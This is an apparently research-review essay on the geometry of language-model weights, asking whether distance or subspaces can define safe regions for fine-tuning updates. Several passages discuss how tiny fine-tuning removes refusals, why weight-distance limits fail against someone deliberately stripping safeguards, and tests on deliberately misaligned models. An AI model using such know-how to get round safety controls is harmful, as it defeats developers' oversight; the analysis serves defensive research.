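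The theorem needs a score between 0 and 1 and a reliable value of p, which Chen and colleagues estimate by sampling. It also applies only to a model that runs with the noise. A noise-free copy of the fine-tuned model could do worse, and so could the noisy model on prompts outside the benchmark.

Within those limits, the result gives a certified region, meaning a set of weights that all provably meet a specification, but Chen and colleagues put its radius at only about 0.01. Every fine-tuned model they measured lay outside it, including the one that had moved only 0.071. The model tolerates random noise about 25,000 times as long as this radius. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning can safely move the weights much further than the bound allows, because it doesn't follow the worst direction. That is reasonable for a cooperative developer, but someone trying to remove a model's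 safeguards will deliberately look for a bad direction.

### Why so many directions are flat

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a way to count the weight settings near a trained model that do almost as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose error exceeds the model's own by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) becomes proportional to

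ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient, which is also the title of their paper. The multiplicity m is a whole number, and when it is 1 the logarithm disappears.

Two models with two weights each illustrate what λ measures. Both should output zero. The first outputs w₁ and w₂ separately, so its squared error is w₁² + w₂². The second outputs their product, as if the weights were in successive layers, so its squared error is w₁²w₂².

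For ε = 10⁻⁴, the good settings of the first model form a disc of radius 0.01 around the origin, with area π × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.0003. The good settings of the second model are those with |w₁w₂| < 0.01, which include both axes because the product is zero when either weight is zero. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, these settings form a cross whose arms reach the edges. In the quarter where both weights are positive, the strip with w₁ below 0.01 has area 0.01. The rest lies under the curve w₂ = 0.01/w₁ and has area 0.01 × ln(100), or about 0.046. The four quarters together have an area of about 0.22, roughly 700 times that of the disc.

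The difference widens as the tolerance gets stricter. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the disc is 10,000 times smaller than before, but the cross is only about 55 times smaller. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1, while the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Distance from the origin is a poor guide to error in the second model. The setting (1, 0) is one unit away and has no error, while (0.2, 0.2) is only 0.28 away but has an error of 0.0016, which is 16 times the tolerance.

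If every direction in a model with d weights mattered, as in the disc, λ would be d/2. Networks have lower values because many weight changes cancel out or have no effect. Lau and colleagues proved that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) confirmed in experiments that rescaling the units of a ReLU network does not affect their estimates of λ if they adjust the sampling method suitably. The contents of a ball, by contrast, depend on where in the orbit its centre lies.

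Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the only known exact method is intractable in general, although the values are known for deep linear networks, which have no activation function. Researchers instead estimate λ by moving the weights at random near the trained model, with a pull towards low loss and towards the starting point, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate. Furman and Lau's estimates matched the known values in linear networks with up to 100 million weights.

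*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that the estimates correlate closely with how far quantisation and other methods can compress language models in the Pythia family.

Even an exact λ would not give the radius of a ball, because λ describes how volume shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero, not where the edge lies at a tolerance that matters in practice. λ also depends on the data used to measure the loss, and a model's loss on general text may barely change when the model stops refusing harmful requests.

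### Estimating the size of the region

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) try to measure the volume of the region of weights in which a network's behaviour stays close to the original. They count an altered network as behaving like the original if its output probabilities stay close on a sample of data. For the language model Pythia 31M, the limit is an average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of 0.01 nats. They move from the original weights in a random direction and find the distance r at which the network crosses this limit. Repeating this for many directions gives the volume, which is proportional to the average of rⁿ for a network with n weights.

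The exponent makes this average very hard to estimate. For n = 31 million, a direction whose edge is 1% further away counts about 10^134,000 times as much. A few very long directions can therefore account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose show that their result is, in effect, a lower bound. They raised it by sampling more often from directions that appear flat in the optimiser's records, but they don't know how far it is from the true value.

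Some weights can move any distance without changing the measured behaviour. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, certain pixels were never used in the test images, so the weights attached to them could take any value and the region's volume was infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure the region using the distribution from which training draws its starting weights. This gives the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall in the region, which for the trained Pythia 31M is about one in 10^360,000,000.

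This probability fell as training progressed. It was also lower for an image classifier deliberately trained to do badly on certain held-out images than for a normal one. Both results fit the idea that more complex behaviour occupies less of weight space. But for Pythia, the volume grew as the tolerance to the power n/2, as if there were no flat directions, which does not fit easily with singular learning theory. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that this comes from using KL divergence instead of loss, or from the weighting, which limits how far flat directions extend.

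The method also finds only settings that a straight line can reach without leaving the region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that such estimates understate the volume. In the six-weight network from the previous section, rescaling the first unit by c = 100 gives a network that behaves identically. But halfway along the straight line to that network, the input weight is 50.5 and the output weight is 1.01, so the unit contributes about 51·ReLU(x) instead of 2·ReLU(x).

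The estimate also leaves out reordered copies, although they would hardly change it. The starting distribution treats the units of a layer alike, so each copy is as likely as the original. Even if Pythia 31M had 10^1,700,000 such copies, as many as the far larger model in the previous section, the chance would rise only to one in 10^358,300,000.

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that volume could eventually help to detect unwanted hidden behaviour. EleutherAI, the research group where they did this work, later tested it on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. These models changed slightly less under weight noise than aligned ones did, the opposite of what the group had expected, and volume distinguished the two kinds poorly. The size of a region around a model is evidently not a reliable sign of what the model does.

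### Paths between separately trained networks

Two networks trained from different starting points usually end up with weights that are far apart, yet a path of low loss can often connect them. Researchers call this mode connectivity. Chen and colleagues suggest that mode connectivity partly explains the basins they found, because if networks with many spare weights have connected optima, equivalent settings may lie close enough together to form one wide region.

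The connecting path is often curved, because the straight line averages units that compute different functions. For example, the midpoint between the six-weight network θ = (1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 3) and its swapped copy (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2) is (0, 0.5, 2.5, 0, 0.5, 2.5), which outputs 2.5 for every input, whereas both endpoints output 20 at x = 10. Reordering the copy's units to match the original makes the two settings identical. Units in separately trained networks match only approximately, but matching them first sometimes keeps the loss low along the straight line.

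The way a network works can change along a low-loss path. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 10 and the correct output is x. ReLU(x) and 10 − ReLU(10 − x) both give this output on all these inputs. A network can compute both and output c times the first plus 1 − c times the second. Moving c gradually from 1 to 0 then replaces one mechanism with the other while the training error stays at zero, but the output at x = 20 changes from 20 to 10.

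*Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, a report on a research sprint of a week and a half, started from the opposite conjecture, that small steps at constant loss could not change a network's internal mechanism, so two good networks would share a core. The team trained two image classifiers on the same task, deleted the small weights of each, and compared the pruned networks on images of handwritten digits, which neither had seen. Pruning did not obviously make the networks more alike. This is only weak evidence about paths, because the team never built one between the networks. A reader's comment raised much the same objection as the example above, that unused units could form a second mechanism, which then gradually takes over.

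Low loss along a path doesn't show that every network on it behaves alike outside the test data. A dangerous response to a rare prompt could appear or disappear along the path.

### What radius would a ball need?

A developer might approve any update that moves Qwen2.5-7B's weights by at most 84, because random noise of that size left the model's safety score intact. This limit would reject the long-context version, which is 152 from the original, but approve the version fine-tuned on harmful examples, which is only 0.071 away. A limit of 0.05 would reject the harmful version, but it would also reject a light fine-tuning run on Alpaca, which moved the weights by 3.14.

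A ball around forbidden weights has the same problem in reverse. Its radius has to be in the hundreds to cover ordinary fine-tuned versions, and a ball that large also contains settings in which the dangerous ability has collapsed. Those settings may be a tiny share of the ball's volume, but people who fine-tune models do not choose directions at random, so a model whose developer has deliberately removed the ability could still be inside the ball.

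A ball around the original weights θ also excludes most copies of the model that behave identically, unless the ball is very large. Randomly rotating the residual stream gives a copy whose weight vector is nearly perpendicular to θ and about as long, so by Pythagoras' theorem it is about √2 × ‖θ‖ away. The all-zero setting is closer, at a distance of ‖θ‖. Any ball large enough to include a typical rotated copy therefore also includes the all-zero model, which gives the same output for every prompt.

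## How small a change of weights can change behaviour?

Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights a distance of 0.071. Random noise could move them more than a thousand times as far without lowering the model's safety score. For a single layer, we can calculate exactly how small a weight change can be and still change behaviour.

### The smallest change in one layer

A layer multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W. To change the output Wz by a chosen amount δ, we have to add a matrix ΔW for which ΔWz = δ. Many matrices satisfy this. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give a formula for the smallest one, measuring size by the same Euclidean distance as before. For a single input it reduces to

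ΔW = δzᵀ / ‖z‖²,

which has size ‖δ‖/‖z‖.

Suppose a unit has weights (1, 1) and receives the input (3, 4), so its sum is 7. The formula raises the sum to 8 by adding (3, 4)/25 = (0.12, 0.16) to the weights, a change of size 0.2. Changing only the first weight would require a change of 0.33. Adding a nonzero multiple of (4, −3) as well would not affect the sum, because 4·3 − 3·4 = 0, but it would make the total change larger, because (4, −3) is perpendicular to (0.12, 0.16). Evans and Tanner use the same argument for matrices in their proof.

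In a wide layer, a very small weight change can shift an output noticeably. If the input z has 4,096 entries of size 1, its length is 64, and the smallest weight change that raises one output by 1 has size 1/64, or about 0.016. Each of the 4,096 weights involved moves by only 0.00024. Random noise of the same total size, spread over a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, would typically shift that output by 0.00024 instead of 1. Choosing the direction therefore makes the change about 4,096 times as effective.

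For several inputs, we put the input vectors in the columns of a matrix Z and the desired output changes in the columns of a matrix D. The smallest weight change is D times the pseudoinverse of Z, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. Setting a column of D to zero requires the output for that input to stay exactly the same.

Suppose a layer's output should change by δ for input z₁ but stay the same for z₂. The smallest weight change that does this has size ‖δ‖/(‖z₁‖ sin φ), where φ is the angle between the two inputs, because it can act only on the part of z₁ perpendicular to z₂. At 90°, the change is no larger than it would be if z₂'s output were free to vary, while at 6° it is nearly ten times as large. A small change can therefore alter a model's response to one rare prompt and leave every tested response the same, as long as the layer represents that prompt differently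 enough from the test prompts. This becomes impossible only when the test inputs span the layer's entire input space, because any change to W then alters the output for at least one of them.

The rank of the smallest weight change is at most the number of inputs whose outputs change. When the output changes for only one input, this weight change has rank 1, so the smallest possible LoRA adapter can represent it.

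When more layers follow, we first work backwards from the desired final output to the change δ that this layer must produce. The formula stays exact if the later layers are invertible near that point. ReLU units that output zero break this condition, but an approximate inverse can still give an upper limit on the smallest change.

Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points into four classes. Switching the class of one point took a change of 0.421 in the first layer but only 0.104 in the fourth. They also trained each layer to switch the class while penalising large changes. Training never switched the class with less than the calculated minimum change, and the closest result to the minimum was a change of 0.110 in the fourth layer. Allowing several layers to change together can never increase the smallest total change.

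Other architectures have a proven lower limit on the size of a weight change that can switch the answer. Let γ be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and let L be the most that the scores can move per unit of distance in weight space. The change must then have a size of at least γ/(√2·L). With a margin of 2 and L = 100, for example, no change smaller than 0.014 can switch the answer. A change of that size may still not switch it, because the limit is calculated for the worst direction. The limit also covers only one input. A language model that always picks the highest-scoring next word makes the same kind of choice at every step, and switching one early word can change the rest of its reply.

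### Training a model with 13 numbers

A change can also be small in that very few numbers describe it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, by training 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 26 bytes. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%.

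Ordinary LoRA cannot get that small. Even at rank 1 it trains two full-length vectors for every matrix it adapts, which comes to about 3 million numbers for Llama3-8B. Morris and colleagues start from a more compact method, LoRA-XS, which uses the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ. This writes W as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how much of the input lies along one direction (a column of V), multiplies that amount by a strength (an entry of Σ), and sends the result out along another direction (a column of U). LoRA-XS keeps only the r strongest pieces and trains a small r × r matrix R that recombines them:

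W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ.

Morris and colleagues use r = 2, so R contains four numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces R with v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u, where the P's are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices and training adjusts only the v's. This model has 28 blocks with seven adapted matrices each, so one v per adapted matrix would give 196 trainable numbers. TinyLoRA can reduce this further by making several adapted matrices share the same v's, and all 196 can share a single v.

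As with LoRA, these few numbers still change nearly every weight in the adapted matrices. The 26 bytes are useless without the original model and the recipe for the fixed matrices. But a partly random 13-dimensional slice of the 7.6-billion-dimensional weight space contains a model noticeably better at maths than the original.

The size of the improvement is less clear than the headline figures suggest. In a second experiment, which used harder training problems, Morris and colleagues list the model's GSM8K score before training as 88.2% instead of 76%, and training 13 numbers raised it only to 91.8%. Harder tests give better evidence of a large gain. Accuracy on AMC23, a set of competition problems, rose from 30% to 54.5%. Averaged over six tests, training 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training every weight. The average reached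 53.2% with 196 numbers and 55.2% with every weight trained.

These results come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favours the attempts that reach the right answer. Supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce written solutions, did much worse with so few numbers. In the first experiment, reinforcement learning reached 91% with 13 numbers and 95% with 120, while supervised training reached 83% and 84%. Supervised training worked best with at least a million numbers.

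Morris and colleagues' hypothesis, which fits the results, is that the difference comes from how much the model has to absorb under each method. A written solution contains the reasoning that matters, but also particular wording and layout, and supervised training pushes the model to match all of it. In reinforcement learning the model writes the solutions itself, and the only new information is whether each one is correct, so four attempts at a problem provide at most four bits. Features of the text unrelated to correctness appear in both right and wrong attempts, so their effects tend to cancel over many attempts.

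The method worked less well on Llama models, which needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same performance and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer numbers to get within 5% of the performance of full training.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) re-ran TinyLoRA on ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They also replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries values of the v's, scores each resulting model on training problems and uses the scores to choose what to try next. When adjusting up to four numbers, this search did at least as well overall as reinforcement learning, using about 30% of the computation. A person can therefore find useful changes of this kind by running the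 model, without calculating gradients.

TinyLoRA is a problem for a rule that exempts minor updates, because its 26-byte update is about as minor as an update can be in file size or number of trained values.

### Are there better models all around the original?

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and did no training at all. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight and tested the resulting models. They define the solution density as

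δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the score on a task, ε is the noise and m is the required improvement. If a model scores 60% and 30 out of 1,000 noisy copies score at least 65%, the density for an improvement of 5 points is 0.03.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the density grew steadily from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion one. With m = 0, which counts every copy that at least matches the original, it rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. The noise moves the small model's weights a distance of about 22 and the large model's about 180, so the larger model tolerated a much longer move. Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of solutions, and a solution near a small model as a needle in a haystack.

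Gan and Isola also tested whether the better copies were better at everything. They ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. The result is 0 if every task ranks the copies in the same order and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It increased with model size, and many copies did well on some tasks and badly on others. Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists. But the measure would also be close to 1 if the copies were equally good and their scores differed only by chance.

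A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that varied pre-training gives a network neighbours with varied behaviour. They trained simple networks to continue curves, then randomly changed the weights. Changes to a network trained on many kinds of curve produced many different continuations of a straight line, some of them very accurate. Changes to an untrained network produced nothing useful. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, and its neighbours all behaved similarly.

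To exploit the thicket, Gan and Isola generated 5,000 noisy copies of the model, scored them on 200 training problems, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to each test problem by vote. This did about as well as reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation. In a smaller run with 3,000 copies of Qwen2.5-3B, the vote reached 86.7% on GSM8K. Of that score, 19 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong.

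### The same gains with frozen weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains and then removed the weight changes step by step. Adding noise to a single block of the model kept much of the improvement. Adding noise to a single component of the first block also kept much of it, including at least 85% on Countdown.

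Finally, Dufour and colleagues left all the weights unchanged. A language model gives every word fragment in its vocabulary a score before choosing the next one. They drew one random number per word fragment and added the same numbers to the scores at every step of every problem. One set of numbers might make a model slightly more likely to choose "so" and less likely to choose "therefore". Each set defines one member of the group, and the selection and voting work as before.

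With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while noise in the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of copies. In a larger comparison that followed Gan and Isola's original set-up, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three of the other six. Even a vote over 50 ordinary random answers from the unaltered model reached 77.7% on MATH-500. Most of the improvement in strong models therefore seems to come from voting on varied answers, while weaker models also benefit from selecting the better members.

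Dufour and colleagues also looked for the experts directly. The best noisy copy of OLMo-3-7B gained 11 points on the Countdown problems used to select it, but only 2.4 on new ones. On 200 new problems, selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. The noise directions of the 50 best copies were no more alike than random directions. Selection therefore does not seem to have found a cluster of experts.

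They do fit the more modest claim that many neighbours are about as good as the original. Gan and Isola measured density by comparing single copies with the original, so voting cannot explain the densities they found. Format may explain part of them, since a correct answer in the wrong place gets no credit under strict marking, and a slight shift in word probabilities can fix the placement. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest density at 32 billion, so larger models may have neighbours that noise on the outputs can't reproduce.

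The dispute makes little difference to anyone drawing a region in weight space. Voting helps only if the models give different answers, so under either explanation, models within an ordinary distance of the original respond differently to the same problems. The frozen-weight result adds another difficulty: adding random numbers to the output scores changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so no restriction on weight values would detect the change.

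### Does fine-tuning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Twenty-six bytes, or 208 bits, are far too few to store a mathematics course, so nearly all the mathematical knowledge in the improved Qwen model must already have been in the original. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may have changed only the style of its answers, for example by making them longer, which is known to help with mathematics.

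Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this idea more broadly, on 18 language models. They began by taking trained LoRA adapters apart. At each matrix, an adapter adds the vector ΔWz to the output for input z. If μ is the average input, this splits into

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

The first part is constant across inputs, and only the second varies. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the adapter's improvement on average.

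Gröger and colleagues then trained the constant part directly, as one vector per layer, added to the model's internal state at every position of every input. Average accuracy was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for a rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the unadapted models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method trains about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for the LoRA. Because the vectors are the same for every input, any difference between the model's answers to two questions has to come from the frozen weights. They conclude that the models already had the ability and the vectors only put it to use.

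This is good evidence for those tasks. However, when Gröger and colleagues removed the constant part from the trained LoRA adapters, 61% of the improvement remained, so the adapters also had another way to produce much of it. In addition, 40,000 numbers can store new information. Two of the other behaviours they tested required the model to learn an arbitrary letter cipher or a table of word pairs, which pre-training could not have taught it, and a constant vector matched LoRA on both. In such cases, training adds the rule and the original model contributes only the ability to apply one. Gröger and colleagues therefore check whether the model also improves on inputs absent from the training data, since a stored list of answers would not help there.

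Saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of pre-training show that the effect of a small change depends partly on what the model has already learned. After 9 billion tokens of text, a constant push already raised accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. But on science questions, adapted versions did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had read 105 billion tokens. At 9 billion tokens, LoRA could get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while the constant push managed only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens the two were about equal, so the early LoRA adapters were apparently supplying something that the model did not yet have.

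So fine-tuning can do both, but in a well-trained model a large part of the improvement on ordinary tests comes from abilities already present. This evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, classification and mathematics, and doesn't show whether the same holds for a long, specialised task such as writing working exploit code. Where it does hold, a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability may need only a small or simple change to its weights to pass.

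Gröger and colleagues also offer an explanation of the thickets. For nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, they measured how far they could lengthen, shorten or turn the constant push before it stopped working. Typically a push kept 90% of its effect between 0.8 and 1.34 times its trained length, and when turned by up to 34°. The limit fell to 13° when the turn was towards the push for a different trait. They then searched for the same behaviours with 300 random weight changes per model. In the eight models where the search found anything, it found none of the behaviours with the narrowest ranges and 17% of those with the widest.

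This gives the geometric claim some support, since the amount of room around a behaviour helps predict whether random noise will produce it. But the search failed in most cases even for the widest ranges. Random noise often produces a model that scores slightly better on a test, but seldom one with a particular new behaviour chosen in advance. Training produces such behaviours easily because it changes the weights in a chosen direction.

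### Why distance does not rank behaviour

A change ΔW affects a layer's output only through ΔWz, so its effect depends on how it lines up with the inputs z that the layer receives. Suppose that the layer from the earlier example, whose input has length 64, only receives inputs orthogonal to some direction q. A change of size 1/64 along z raises an output by 1, while a change of size 100 along q, which is 6,400 times as large, has no effect.

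A ball wide enough for the harmless change also contains a change of size 100 along z, which shifts the output by 6,400. Trained networks may have few completely unused directions, but they have many that hardly matter, which cause the same problem.

One remedy is to measure distance by how much the model's outputs change on a set of prompts, so that the long harmless change has a distance of zero. But this measure depends on which prompts are chosen. The single-layer formula shows how a weight change can leave the outputs on all of them the same while altering the response to another prompt.

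It also doesn't track how much behaviour changes on the prompts it does include. Suppose a model is about to respond to a dangerous request, and the first word of a refusal has a score of 5.01 while the first word of a helpful answer has 5.00. If the model always picks the highest-scoring word, raising the helpful word's score by 0.02 turns the refusal into the start of an answer. Raising an irrelevant word's score from −10 to −8 is a change 100 times as large, but it leaves the reply the same.

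## Does a behaviour sit in identifiable weights or directions?

Since the direction of a weight change matters more than its length, a restriction could specify directions instead of a maximum distance. If refusing harmful requests depended on a short list of weights, or on a few directions that no other behaviour depended on, a developer could forbid changes to those and allow every other update. A regulator could treat a dangerous ability in the same way.

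### Models trained on the same data cluster together

Early evidence suggested that a behaviour might sit in identifiable directions. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base hundreds of times on text-classification datasets. They subtracted the pretrained weights from each fine-tuned model to get a "task vector", the distance and direction that training had moved the weights. A clustering algorithm then grouped 280 models by the angles between their task vectors, without using dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets with 98% accuracy and, in a separate clustering, the types of task with 90% accuracy. Clustering by Euclidean distance instead of angle gave no clear groups.

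The space between the models in a cluster also contained good models. Gueta and colleagues took random weighted averages of models trained on MNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Every average they sampled did better on MNLI than every model trained on other data, and in 88% of comparisons it also beat the models it came from. But performance soon collapsed when they extended the line between two models past either end, so the region has steep edges and ordinary fine-tuning stops close to them.

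This looks like the kind of region a restriction needs, but good models also lie outside it. Across a family of such inference tasks, models trained on the family beat models trained on something else in only 75% of pairings. Gueta and colleagues froze each network and trained a new output layer for the target dataset before testing it. Their scores therefore measure how useful a model's internal processing is for a task, rather than how the model behaves when run unchanged.

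### Why the clusters need a common starting point

Gueta and colleagues found that models cluster like this only if they start from the same pretrained model. The symmetries of the weights explain why. If fine-tuning the six-weight network θ = (1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 3) raises the first unit's output weight from 2 to 2.1, the task vector is (0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0). The same change in the swapped copy, (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2), gives the task vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1). The two fine-tuned networks compute the same function, but their task vectors are perpendicular.

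Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so each unit keeps roughly the same function it had in the pretrained model. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can therefore learn a task by changing the same weights in similar ways. Separately pretrained models don't share this layout, so a region mapped around one doesn't indicate where to look around another.

### How few weights carry a skill or a fact?

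Within one family, the weights that matter can be very few. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) describes a search for a small set of weights that carries what fine-tuning added. The set keeps its fine-tuned values, and all other weights go back to their pretrained ones. On a group of language tasks, one weight in 10,000 was enough to recover 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy for RoBERTa, and five in 10,000 for GPT-2.

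That shows that a small set can be sufficient, but not whether it is the only sufficient set, which a restriction depends on.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films, then had the models complete sentences with the co-star's name. While a model processed each sentence, the researchers could switch between its original and fine-tuned weights from one token to the next.

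The fine-tuned weights mattered where the model processed the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer. Using them only in these two places restored nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, while using them everywhere else gave accuracy near zero. For some models and sentence patterns, one of the two places was enough. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the retrieval at the last token depended on attention output matrices and feed-forward layers in the final quarter of the network.

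Such a location would be of little use for defining a restriction. The final quarter of a network contains a large number of weights, which also serve many other facts. "At the last token" does not describe a region of weight space, because an ordinary model uses the same weights at every token. Where either route alone is enough, blocking one leaves the fact available through the other. Nief and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers could change a stored fact by editing many different parts of a model.

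Some researchers doubt that facts are stored in identifiable weights. The "knowledge neuron thesis" holds that feed-forward weights store facts much as a lookup table does. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accept that these weights may hold interpretable patterns but deny that the patterns amount to knowledge. They argue that an explanation also has to include attention and the structure of the layers.

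### Is there a safety subspace?

Researchers have searched hardest for the weights or directions behind safety, because developers want to fine-tune a model without losing its refusals. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions; a plane, for instance, combines two. Any weight change splits into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. If the subspace is the first axis, the change (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 4). If safety had its own subspace, a developer could remove the part of every update that lies inside it and keep the rest.

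Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the aligned version, which had been trained for helpfulness and safety. They used a singular value decomposition to rank the directions of this difference by strength, and took the strongest k as the candidate subspace. They built a second candidate the same way from base models they had trained only on safe answers.

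They then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers. For both kinds of training, the share of the update's squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to k, whereas a subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful update than of the maths update. The chosen directions mattered more than random ones for both maths and harmfulness. Keeping only the part of a maths update inside the subspace improved maths more than keeping the same number of random directions did, and keeping that part of a harmful update made the model more harmful.

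In a more realistic test, the training data was 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. Training on this mix raised Qwen2.5-3B's maths score from 0.61 to 0.73 and its average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. Ponkshe and colleagues then removed the candidate safety directions from the updates. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, while the maths score fell faster.

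Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the updates with one another, in case they had picked the wrong subspace. Safety training and harmful training push the same behaviour in opposite directions, so their updates should overlap most if that behaviour has its own place in the weights. That pair never had the strongest overlap, which was between maths and harmful training in the aligned models and between maths and safety training in the models trained only on safe answers. No single layer separated safety from other learning either. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that no linear subspace isolates it.

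There is strong evidence against a broad safety subspace of the kind that several published defences rely on. A very narrow one would be harder to detect because the overlap measure averages over all the main directions. If two updates have 500 main directions each, one perfectly shared direction adds only 1/500, or 0.002, to the overlap. The tests also cover only flat subspaces, and a set of safe weights could be curved.

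### Wide tolerance in one direction, narrow in another

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, also subtract the base weights from the aligned weights, but treat the result as a single direction. They measured how far a model could move along this alignment direction before it became unsafe, and how far it could move in the direction that fine-tuning on harmful examples takes it. Llama-2 could move 13 times as far in the alignment direction as in the harmful one, Qwen-2 44 times and Gemma-2 67 times. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin, long in one direction.

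Their method, AsFT, adds a penalty to fine-tuning,

loss = task loss + λ‖ΔW⊥‖²,

where ΔW⊥ is the part of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news articles by topic, with up to 20% harmful examples mixed into the data. Averaged over the different mixtures, ordinary fine-tuning led to unsafe answers to 21.5% of malicious requests, and AsFT to 4.1%. Accuracy on the news task was about the same, at 83.3% and 83.8%.

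It is less clear that the penalty works because of the alignment direction. By Yang and colleagues' figures, the cosine between the alignment direction and a harmful update is about 0.0006, so 99.99996% of that update's squared length is perpendicular. Taken literally, the penalty is therefore almost the same as a penalty on any large change. The natural control would be to replace the alignment direction with a random one. However, Lisa, a rival method that also limits how far the weights drift, left 14.5% of answers unsafe in the same test, which counts against the simpler explanation that penalising any large change is enough.

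The basin is also not narrow in every direction perpendicular to the alignment direction. Almost all random directions are close to perpendicular to it, and the work on safety basins found that models tolerate large moves along random directions. The basin is narrow along the harmful direction, which Yang and colleagues found by training the model to be harmful.

The two studies' measurements don't conflict. Yang and colleagues follow one line, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues study a subspace that contains that line and many other directions. If alignment raised two weights by 1 each, the line would contain only the change (1, 1) and its multiples, but a subspace covering both weights would also contain (1, −1). A model can therefore stay safe when its weights move along the line but become unsafe when they move elsewhere in the subspace. Even on the line, moving far enough backwards returns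 the model to its unaligned base version.

They disagree more seriously about how much usefulness these defences remove. Ponkshe and colleagues expect defences based on subspaces to reduce usefulness about as much as harmfulness. Yet when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, AsFT reduced unsafe answers from 56% to 14.4%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 23.8% to 26%. A likely reason is that Ponkshe and colleagues cut pieces out of a finished update, which removes things the model had learned. AsFT instead applies a penalty during training, which gives the model a chance to learn the task in another way. Safe LoRA's results fit this explanation. It projects the update after training, and its accuracy on the news task was almost three points below AsFT's.

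So a cooperative developer can use a penalty to steer fine-tuning towards updates that do less damage to safety, even if safety has no subspace of its own. The penalty won't stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards, because they will leave it out.

### Why freezing the important weights does not work

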